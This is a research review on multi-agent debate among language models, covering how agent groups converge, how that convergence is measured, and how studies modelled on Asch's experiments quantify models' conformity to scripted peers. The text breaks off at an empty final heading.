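# Conformity and convergence in multi-agent language-model deliberation

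## How language-model agents deliberate and how convergence is measured

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Researchers proposed it in 2023 to get more accurate answers from existing models without retraining them. Its most consistent effect is agreement, with most groups settling on a single answer within a few rounds. That answer is sometimes wrong, even in groups where at least one member started with the right one. Psychologists have studied the same problem in human groups since the mid-twentieth century.

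Here, an agent is one running instance of a model, so five agents may be five copies of the same model. A peer is another agent whose answer an agent reads, and an initial answer is one that an agent gives before reading any peer's answer. Convergence means only that the agents' answers grow more alike. One possible cause is conformity, in which an agent moves towards its peers because of what they answered. Agents may also converge because one of them found a good argument, or because they all reach the same answer on a second attempt at the question.

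### Why copies of one model disagree

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs on the same question give the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn, and a cut-off usually excludes the least probable ones. In *Debate or Vote*, for example, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran their agents at temperature 1.0 and drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Because each token joins the text from which the model computes the next, a single different draw early on can lead two copies of a model to reason differently and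 reach different answers.

Independent voting uses this variation by taking the most frequent initial answer, with no exchange between agents. When all the answers are sampled from one model, this is called self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning. They conjectured that sound solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty solutions reach many different answers. Compared with greedy decoding, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra questions of AQuA. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, gained less (4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K). Weighting each PaLM solution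 by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

The correct answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not a majority. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it. The method also requires answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not suit tasks such as writing a biography.

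### The debate procedure

Most later work follows the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which Du, Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an initial answer with its reasoning.
2. Each agent then receives a prompt that contains the full responses of its peers and asks for an updated answer, with the peers' solutions as additional advice.
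3. The agents answer again, all at the same time, and the new responses go into the next round's prompts.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the most frequent answer becomes the group's answer.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent sets up a faulty equation, tries some values and gets 225. The second computes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets the correct total, 595. After reading this, the first agent adopts the figure of 140 rubies but subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. A round later it answers 595, but its final message contains no new calculation and only states agreement with the other agent and repeats that agent's figures. It is unclear from the transcript whether the first agent changed its answer because of the argument or merely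 because a peer held firm.

Debate can also reach an answer that no agent initially proposed, which a vote over the initial answers cannot. In one example, three agents were asked to compute 8+14×15+20−3×26. They first answered 236, −214 and 210, all wrong, but after one exchange all three gave the correct answer, 160.

Researchers count rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the initial answers as the first round, so their standard setting of three agents and two rounds has one revision. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, and Choi and colleagues count the initial answers as round zero, so their two rounds are both revisions.

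The word "debate" has an older use in this field. In a procedure that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two agents argue before a human judge, who decides between them. Those agents try to persuade the judge, whereas the agents discussed here revise their own answers towards a joint one.

### Who reads whom

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes a communication arrangement as a directed graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second can read the first's output. In the all-see-all arrangement, which the original procedure uses, every agent reads every other agent's output. Five agents then make twenty readings per round, and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A sparse arrangement removes some of the arrows. In a ring of five, each agent reads only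 its two neighbours, which halves the readings, but an answer needs two rounds to reach the most distant agents. In a central-aggregator arrangement, one agent collects the others' responses and writes the updated response for the round.

In the central arrangement, the group depends heavily on how one agent interprets the others' responses. When Choi and colleagues ran two rounds with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the group's vote was correct on 64.0% of questions with a central aggregator, 79.3% when every agent saw all the others' responses, and 81.3% in the sparse arrangement. This pattern does not always hold. With Qwen2.5-7B on medical examination questions, the three arrangements scored within about a point of one another.

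Convergence also depends on the order in which agents answer and on how the discussion ends. Agents may answer simultaneously, as above, or in turn, so that later agents can see what earlier ones have just said. The discussion may end with a vote, with a judge agent's decision, or when no agent disagrees. Tillmann found these three rules in most of the systems he reviewed, nearly always with a cap on the number of rounds. Several of the studies he collects report that groups of three or four agents work best and that most groups agree within three rounds.

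### The gains first reported for debate

Du and colleagues ran their main experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model that has since been superseded. They compared debate against a single agent, a single agent that re-examined its own answer once ("reflection"), and a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Single agent | Reflection | Independent voting | Debate |
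|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K word problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU examination questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

The voting baseline used six agents to match the six responses that three debating agents write over two rounds. This matched budget, in which both methods may use the same amount of a stated resource, makes the test fairer than comparing debate with a single agent. The match is approximate because debate generated fewer tokens per question than voting on GSM8K (524 against 660) and more on MMLU (528 against 422). These counts also exclude the peers' responses that every debating agent has to read.

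Most of the tasks had only a hundred questions, so debate's lead over voting on GSM8K amounts to four questions, and the stated uncertainties on the two scores are 3.5 and 3.9 points. Debate also beat voting on two further samples of GSM8K (81% to 76%, and 84% to 76%) and with GPT-4 on the harder MATH problems (56% to 45%). Ten debating agents beat a vote of fifty on GSM8K, 89% to 85%. Exchanging reasoning mattered, since debate scored 63.0% on MMLU, below the vote, when agents saw only their peers' final answers.

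Later work disputes debate's lead over voting, partly because of how a program extracts the final answer from an agent's text. The program marks a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the earlier extraction method, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. They then told each agent to put its answer in a fixed format, and voting led by 94.0% to 88.7%.

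### What the measures count

Individual accuracy is the share of correct answers across all agents and questions. The accuracy of the group's vote is the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is correct. Both can refer to the initial answers or to those after any later round.

Changes of answer connect one round with the next. A harmful change goes from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial change from a wrong answer to a correct one. Individual accuracy rises or falls by exactly the difference between the two:

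change in individual accuracy = (beneficial changes − harmful changes) ÷ (agents × questions)

This sum excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, though they can alter the vote. Rates of change also need a stated denominator. If fifty of a hundred answers were initially correct, ten harmful changes are 10% of all answers but 20% of the correct ones.

Unanimity is the share of questions on which all agents give the same answer. A wrong consensus is a unanimous answer that is incorrect.

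Suppose that five agents answer a question whose correct answer is 12, and then revise twice.

| | Initial answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent 4 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent 5 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Individual accuracy | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Group's vote | 12 (correct) | 12 (correct) | 12 (correct) |
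| Unanimous | no | no | yes |

Two changes are beneficial and none are harmful, so individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. The group's answer, however, is the same as it was before the discussion.

On a second question, three agents might begin with the same wrong answer and two with the right one. If the two give way, individual accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The majority vote again stays the same, but here the group ends in a wrong consensus. The agents may have behaved the same way in both cases, with the minority moving to the most common answer whether or not it was correct. This is called majority herding. On a test where every question starts with a three-to-two split and the initial majority is right 70% of the time, herding alone raises individual accuracy from 54% to 70% and leaves the vote's accuracy at 70%. An experimenter who compared the group after debate with a single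 agent would report a gain of 16 percentage points, even though the agents had not reasoned about the questions during the discussion.

Agents' average individual accuracy and the accuracy of their majority vote can move in opposite directions. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a single Llama-3.1-8B agent averaged 67.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Five such agents averaged 73.1% after two rounds of debate in which each agent saw all the others' responses, but the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 78.0% to 72.7%. The individual gains must have come mostly on questions where they did not change the group's answer, while losses on other questions overturned correct majorities.

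To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers can compare the vote over the agents' initial answers with the same agents' vote afterwards, as Wynn and colleagues do. This comparison favors debate in one respect, because the later vote uses several times as much computation. Comparing the methods at equal computation, as with the six voters and three debaters above, tests whether generating more independent answers would have been a better use of that computation.

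Unanimity alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Du and colleagues report consensus rates of about 89% at the end of debate on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and they acknowledge that the agents sometimes converged on an incorrect answer. When they used a small chat version of Llama, the agents reached 100% consensus on MMLU, but their debates produced the correct answer on 47.7% of the questions. If both figures describe the same runs, more than half of the questions ended in a wrong consensus.

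The wording of the prompt also affects how often agents agree. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a prompt that asked agents to answer "based off" their peers' opinions produced 96.1% consensus after three rounds, compared with 92.3% for a prompt that presented those opinions as additional advice. Agents agreed sooner with the first prompt but gave worse answers. Du and colleagues called their agents "agreeable" and suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses people rate highly, was the cause. A Llama 7B model without this training reached 74.3% consensus on MMLU, compared with 100% for the chat version. However, the chat model was from the Llama 2 generation, so this training may not be the only difference between them.

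## Yielding to a unanimous majority, in people and in single models

In a live debate, every agent's answer can change in every round, so it is hard to tell why any one agent changed its answer. Psychologists in the 1950s used a simpler design in which only one member of the group answered freely and the others followed a script. Researchers have since repeated it with a language model as the member who answers freely.

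### Asch's experiments with lines

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, gathered groups of seven to nine male college students for what looked like a test of eyesight. On each of eighteen trials, the students called out, in seating order, which of three lines matched another line in length. All but one of them were working for Asch. These students gave the same wrong answer on twelve trials, choosing a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. They answered correctly on the other six, which made them more believable. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. Asch told the others not to argue with him, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers.

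People who judged the lines by themselves were right more than 99% of the time. In the group, about a third of the answers on the twelve trials matched the majority's wrong answer. Most answers were still correct, though textbooks usually present this as a finding about conformity. The British Psychological Society points out that 75% of the subjects yielded to the majority at least once and 95% defied it at least once.

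Asch found that the outcome was the same in the few groups where the majority had only five or six members. Unanimity mattered much more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites figures from Asch's first report, published in 1951, in which the rate of conforming answers fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes another variation, in which Asch's helpers all began with correct answers and gradually switched to the wrong one. The subject could hold out as long as one other person still disagreed with the group, and yielded more once that person switched too.

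### Evidence and acceptance

Asch was wary of the word "conformity", which he thought restated what people did without explaining it. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that researchers had been using "group influence" as a label for several different things. They distinguished informational influence, which is taking other people's answers as evidence about what is true, from normative influence, which is going along with others to fit in or avoid disapproval.

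A subject in Asch's classroom might have felt pressure to agree either because agreement among seven people with normal eyesight is good evidence about the length of a line, or because contradicting them in public is unpleasant. In his 1955 article for *Scientific American*, which ShortCutsTV (2016) reprints, Asch describes dissenters who paused, lowered their voices or smiled in embarrassment.

The usual way to separate informational from normative influence is to change who can see a person's answer. The lines and the others' answers provide the same evidence whether the person speaks aloud or writes in secret, so if people yield less in secret, the difference is normative. What people believe afterwards also helps to distinguish the two. Informational influence normally changes a person's real opinion, as BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* explains, whereas someone who only wants to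 fit in can keep believing their original answer.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line-judgment task or a close variant. They found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries that surveys rated as more collectivist. There is therefore no single human rate to compare a model with, although papers on models generally use Asch's 32%.

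### Replacing the subject with a model

The version for language models is a single prompt. It contains a question with lettered options, a list such as "Participant 1: C, Participant 2: C", and a request for the model's own answer. The participants do not exist. Soffer and colleagues used seven of them and had them state a bare letter with no reasoning. They first asked the model each question alone and kept only those it answered correctly. They then asked again in a new conversation, with the seven wrong answers included, and calculated

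conformity rate = answers that match the majority's wrong option ÷ questions the model answered correctly alone

Soffer and colleagues left out the 0.1% of responses that their program could not read. They scripted the other agents' answers, since real agents would have made the pressure vary from trial to trial. They argue that scripting loses little, because a model receives other agents' answers only as text and cannot distinguish a scripted answer from a live one. The test still differs from debate, because a debating agent usually has its own earlier answer and reasoning, along with its peers' reasoning, and the model in this test has none of these.

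*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a long list of other people's answers could confuse a model regardless of what the answers are. Adding more scripted peers who gave randomly chosen wrong answers hardly changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, but its accuracy fell substantially when the peers all gave the same wrong answer.

### Confidence and difficulty

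Zhu and colleagues tested four small models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B) with one to nine peers. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen option when answering alone. All four models had been more confident on the questions where they never gave way, however many peers there were, than on those where they gave way at least once. Llama-3-8B also tended to conform more in subjects that were harder for it, with a correlation of −0.78 between its accuracy and its conformity across the 57 subjects in MMLU.

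Some of this must come from guessing. A model that knows nothing will answer a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time, and filtering for correct answers doesn't remove these lucky guesses. They make up a larger share of the correct answers in hard subjects than in easy ones. The test counts a model as conforming if it abandons a guess when several others disagree, though this is hardly bad behavior.

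The models also conformed more when the peers sounded confident than when they used neutral phrases. Hesitant phrasing reduced conformity in Gemma2 and Llama-3, as one would expect if the models treated the peers' answers as evidence, but it increased conformity in Mistral and Qwen2.

Soffer and colleagues ran the largest of the 2026 tests, with twelve open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's lines. When the models had to answer with only a letter, they conformed on 13.3% of trials on average. One very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40.8%, and no other exceeded 16.9%. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone conformed on 10.4% of trials. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks the other eleven found hardest. Asking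 the models to reason before they answered halved the average, to 6.7%.

These rates are well below Asch's 32%, but the comparison is rough because Asch's subjects could see the right answer. The text version of his task draws each line as a row of equals signs, and models of up to 4 billion parameters chose the right row only 48% of the time when alone, compared with 33% for guessing. On that task, five of the twelve models conformed more often than Asch's subjects, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The task is much closer to what Asch's subjects faced for models of 27 billion parameters or more, which got 96% of the lines right.

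### Right and wrong majorities

If every majority in an experiment is wrong, a model that ignores its peers will get a perfect score. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, also tested what happens when the majority is right. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language, and the model answers after six scripted peers. The table gives beneficial changes as a percentage of the questions each model got wrong alone, and harmful changes as a percentage of those it got right alone.

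| Model | Beneficial changes, six correct peers | Harmful changes, six wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.9 | 61.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0 | 10.0 |

Qwen2-7B went along with its peers almost regardless of what they answered. Llama3.1-70B resisted its peers when they were wrong (right-hand column), but nearly as much when they were correct. Qwen2-72B, Llama3-70B and Llama3.1-405B were more useful to a group because they accepted corrections roughly two to three times as often as errors. The harmful column includes any wrong answer, not just the majority's, so its rates would be somewhat lower under Soffer and colleagues' definition. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

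### Peers with a history

Weng and colleagues also tested a Trust protocol, in which the six peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then give a wrong answer to the last one. Nobody tells the model that the earlier answers were right, so it has to judge them itself. Trusting peers with a good record is sensible, but here it leads the model to a wrong answer. With five earlier rounds, Llama3-70B abandoned 44.4% of its correct answers, compared with 14.7% when the wrong peers had no history. With one earlier round, it abandoned 33.9%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 24.4% to 37.9%, while Qwen2-72B's hardly changed (28.9% to 30.5%).

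In the Doubt protocol, the reverse of Trust, the peers answer wrongly in the earlier rounds and correctly in the last. Llama3.1-8B then gave wrong answers to 91.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity. Averaged over the largest model in each of five series, their conformity rate is 47.2% in the Doubt protocol, compared with 31.3% in the Trust protocol and 23.5% for wrong peers with no history. But a model that moves away from its peers' current answer is showing distrust, so the Doubt results should not be counted as evidence that models follow majorities. That includes their clearest result on majority size, in which Llama3-70B's rate falls from 69.9% with six agreeing peers to 32.6% with three.

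### One ally

A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity among Asch's subjects, but the effect in models is inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues added a peer who gave a different wrong answer from the other peers. This reduced conformity markedly in Gemma2 and Llama-3, and less in the other two models, which had conformed less to begin with. In BenchForm's Trust protocol, however, Qwen2-72B abandoned about 30% of its correct answers when all six peers were wrong and 39.9% when one of the six gave the correct answer.

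Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter may make conformity worse, but the history they gave the dissenter offers another explanation. They had that peer answer wrongly in all the earlier rounds, while the other five answered correctly. The model therefore received the correct answer from the one participant that had always been wrong, which is a fair reason to give that answer less weight.

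The allies in Soffer and colleagues' experiment had no history, so that explanation does not apply. Zero to four of the seven peers gave the correct answer, and the table shows the percentage of trials on which the models still chose the wrong one.

| Correct peers out of seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
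| Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Large models (27 billion and over) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The large models improved with each ally, though only slightly with the first. The small and medium models did not improve much until the correct answer had nearly as many supporters as the wrong one, as if they were counting votes. But counting does not explain why they did slightly worse with one ally than with none. Much of that decline came from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and it almost disappeared when the models reasoned first.

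### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues were mainly interested in group labels. They told the model that it belonged to a group, and marked each peer as a member of the same group or of another. In one version the groups had the arbitrary names Blue and Green. In the others the labels were AI assistant and human, or the model's own family and GPT. The rate without labels was 13.3%.

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
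|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 (not significant) |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4 (not significant) | 6.9 |

Models followed their own group slightly more and the other group much less. People differed in the same direction in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, where they conformed on 58% of trials with their own group and 8% with another. The increases for the models were only three or four points, averaged over twelve models that varied considerably. For model families, only the drop is well supported. A Llama model discounts a majority labelled GPT, but the evidence that it gives extra weight to one labelled Llama is weak. Real debates among copies of one model seldom include such labels.

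Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the one correct peer belonged to the other. In the version where the groups were AI and human, and the one correct peer was human, it was 20.0%. Labels that described the peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited had a larger effect than the group labels, even though the prompt gave no evidence for them. Most of the group effects nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

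### Frontier models and close alternatives

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models that, unlike those discussed so far, are at or near today's frontier: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They used only ten questions but asked each one hundreds of times to see how a model's whole spread of answers shifted.

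The questions were sentences with a missing word, in the style of an old American college entrance test. Each model first filled the blank 100 times. For a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's most common word was "relentless". The researchers then collected other words the model had used and words it had never used, some close in meaning to its most common word and some far from it. They offered the model two of these words and two fillers as a multiple-choice question, 100 times alone and 100 times after a report that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often. If the model picked that word 20 times alone and 69 times after the report, the shift would be 49 points.

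That was in fact the average shift with ten participants when the model had used both words itself. With a single participant it was 22 points. When ten participants favored a word the model had never used, the average shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favorite, 24 if it was at a medium distance and zero if it was far. The number of participants mattered up to five, but adding more changed the averages by less than three points. All six models shifted. With ten participants and two of the model's own words, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

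The 49-point shift and the 13.3% conformity rate measure different things. The questions behind the shift often have several acceptable answers, so a model that switches from one good word to another has not made a mistake. The experiment shows that frontier models switch easily between options they already find plausible but are very hard to move to one they don't. In a debate, the danger would come from questions where the wrong answer looks nearly as good as the right one.

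Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate a shift to a word the model had used before with informational influence, and say that a shift to a word it had never used is closer to normative influence. They add that these are only names for two settings and do not imply that a model feels pressure. Even as names, the terms are too strong. A word with a 3% chance of appearing on each trial will be absent from 100 trials about one time in twenty, so some of the "never used" words may just be less common choices. And if the models were yielding to fit in, it is unclear why they refused so completely when the word was far in meaning.

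### Whether a model can conform to fit in

A model has no standing in the group to lose and will not meet the other participants again, but it could have learned from human writing to behave as people do when they have something to lose. If its answers changed when the prompt altered only their social consequences, that would be evidence that it had.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested this with a question that has no right answer. The model plays one of twenty people at a meeting who must choose a banana or an apple to display in a room. In the prompt, the model privately prefers one fruit and learns that several colleagues prefer the other. One sentence then specifies either a secret ballot or one where everyone will see the model's name and vote. Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B)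 voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public ballot, but it too conformed more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B did not react to any of the changes.

This is the right kind of comparison, and it shows that the social setting can alter a model's vote, but it is weaker evidence that models conform in order to be accepted. The prompt asks the model to act as an employee, and a person who did not much care about fruit might go along with colleagues in a public vote. A model that writes what such an employee would do is playing the part correctly. Neither fruit is a wrong answer, so the model can also give way without making an error. The paper describes only one agenda, and although the researchers ran each condition 120 times, they set most of the models to little or no randomness,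 so the repetitions add little. They also found that the public ballot and a sentence about better-informed colleagues moved the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B in different directions in its earlier layers, but two sentences with different meanings would probably do that anyway.

A stricter test would combine the secret ballot with factual questions the model reliably answers correctly on its own. If voting publicly made it give more wrong answers than voting secretly, role-play would be a less plausible explanation, especially if the prompt did not assign it a role.

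The meaningless colour labels are in some ways better evidence that models are doing something other than weighing evidence. A peer's colour, Blue or Green, has no bearing on whether it is right, yet the labels cut conformity from 13.3% to 4.2%. Soffer and colleagues think that models picked up the habit from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders. If so, the models are copying normative behaviour without having the motive for it.

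Asking a model why it changed its answer is unlikely to settle the question. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which their answers had changed to match their peers' or had become wrong after the peers responded. Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260.

### When yielding is reasonable

Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, and that each of its peers is right 60% of the time. They all judge independently, and their mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. The model thinks the answer is B. Each peer who says C makes C more likely relative to B by a factor of 0.6 ÷ (0.4 ÷ 3), or 4.5. The model's own judgment counts for B by a factor of 0.9 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 3), or 27. If seven peers say C, then

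odds of C against B = 4.5⁷ ÷ 27 ≈ 1,400 to 1

and the model should plainly change its answer, although it is much more reliable than any one of the others. Three peers would already be enough (about 3.4 to 1), and two would not.

One ally makes little difference to this calculation. With six peers for C and one for B, the odds in favor of C are 4.5⁵ ÷ 27, still about 68 to 1. The large models' slight response to a first ally is therefore not obviously irrational, and the stronger response of Asch's subjects needs explaining. Either the ally relieved their discomfort at standing alone, or the first sign of disagreement made them doubt the majority's reliability. By the same calculation, subjects who believed that seven others were judging the same lines honestly and independently should have yielded nearly every time, but they held out on about two trials in three.

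The result depends most on the assumption that the peers answer independently. If six of the peers had copied the seventh, their seven answers would count as one, and the odds would be 6 to 1 in favor of the model's own answer. Copies of one model that read the same question fall somewhere between independence and copying, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The model cannot work out how independent the answers are if it sees only seven identical letters.

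## What makes an agent change its answer

An agent that switches to a peer's answer might have made the same change if it had only been asked again. To check this, an experimenter has to have the same agent answer a second time without seeing any other agent's answer.

### Answering again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used this control with five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU examination questions. The agents initially disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. The researchers had complete data for 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 initial answers to follow. From each one, they ran three separate revisions:

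1. In the reflection condition, the prompt repeated the question and the agent's initial answer, and asked it to reconsider.
2. In the answers-only condition, the prompt also listed the four peers' answers.
3. In the full-exchange condition, it listed the peers' answers and their reasoning.

| | Answers changed (%) | Individual accuracy, disagreement questions (%) | Accuracy of the group's vote, all questions (%) | Tokens per question |
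|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | – | 36.88 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reflection | 36.98 | 42.17 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Answers only | 46.85 | 44.48 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Full exchange | 50.56 | 45.87 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

In the reflection condition, 37% of the answers changed without any peers. Seeing peers' answers raised this by only ten percentage points, so the peers don't account for all the changes in the third row. More than half of the agents that changed after seeing their peers' answers (1,342 of 2,436) had also changed in reflection, though not always to the same answer.

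To isolate the peers' effect, Hao and colleagues set aside the 1,923 cases in which the agent changed its answer in reflection. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 (29.3%), the agent adopted a peer's answer in the answers-only condition. In another 487 cases, it adopted one only after seeing the peers' reasoning.

The 29.3% could be too high or too low. Each agent reflected only once, and some that kept their answer might have changed it on a second try. If such an agent happened to switch to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition, it counted as conforming. But excluding every agent that changed its answer in reflection also removes some that their peers did influence.

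A further experiment leaves little doubt that peers affect an agent's answer. In 250 cases where the agent's initial answer was wrong and it had kept that answer after reflection, the researchers showed it answers from four invented peers. When none of the peers was correct, 5.6% of the agents' new answers were correct. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The questions and initial answers were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the peers' answers.

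Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers'. On the questions where their own agents disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so peers can also make an unstable model change its answers less often. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answers. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when prompted to "reconsider". A debate prompt that asks agents to reconsider will therefore produce some changes by itself.

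### Corrections, errors and the group's answer

The 960 adoptions in the main experiment included 349 beneficial changes, 295 harmful ones and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Beneficial changes only slightly outnumbered harmful ones, but in 891 of the 1,811 stable cases that started wrong, the agent had no correct peer whose answer it could adopt. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started right with agents that started wrong and had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's initial answer. The agents that started wrong adopted the correct answer in 33.1% of cases, and those that started right adopted a wrong one in 24.4%.

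Even so, full exchange did not make the group's vote more accurate. The vote was right on 77.35% of questions after either reflection or full exchange, and full exchange used 57% more tokens. Compared with reflection, full exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. A modest benefit is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points over all 4,900 questions. That is equivalent to nearly three points either way on the 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed.

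*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer comparison of debate and reflection, with three copies of a model and three rounds of revision. The reflecting agents had as many turns as the debating ones, though less to read. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, the difference in voting accuracy was inconclusive. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vote was more accurate with debate, mainly because that model got worse when it reflected alone. Debate produced more wrong consensus than reflection in all three models, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

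In runs of twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had started in disagreement ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. It is 0 if they err independently, so that they count as three voters, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, so that they count as one. After twelve rounds, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters and the reflecting agents as 1.70 to 2.10. Much of this follows from the unanimity, since agents that give the same answer are right or wrong together.

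If peers cause both corrections and errors, a general instruction to resist them should prevent both. Hao and colleagues tested this on the 20% of agents they predicted were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, using only information available before the exchange, such as how many peers already agreed with the agent. They told these agents to change their initial answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong. Among these agents, adoptions that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one fell by 1.4 percentage points, those that replaced a wrong answer with a correct one fell by 2.1, and those that replaced one wrong answer with another fell by 5.5. Accuracy did not measurably change (−0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0).

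The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers gave it only to high-risk agents they already knew to be correct. Every change of answer in that group was a mistake, so discouraging change was almost certain to help. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which agents are correct, and the researchers were much worse at predicting harmful adoptions than adoptions in general.

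### What in a peer's message has the effect

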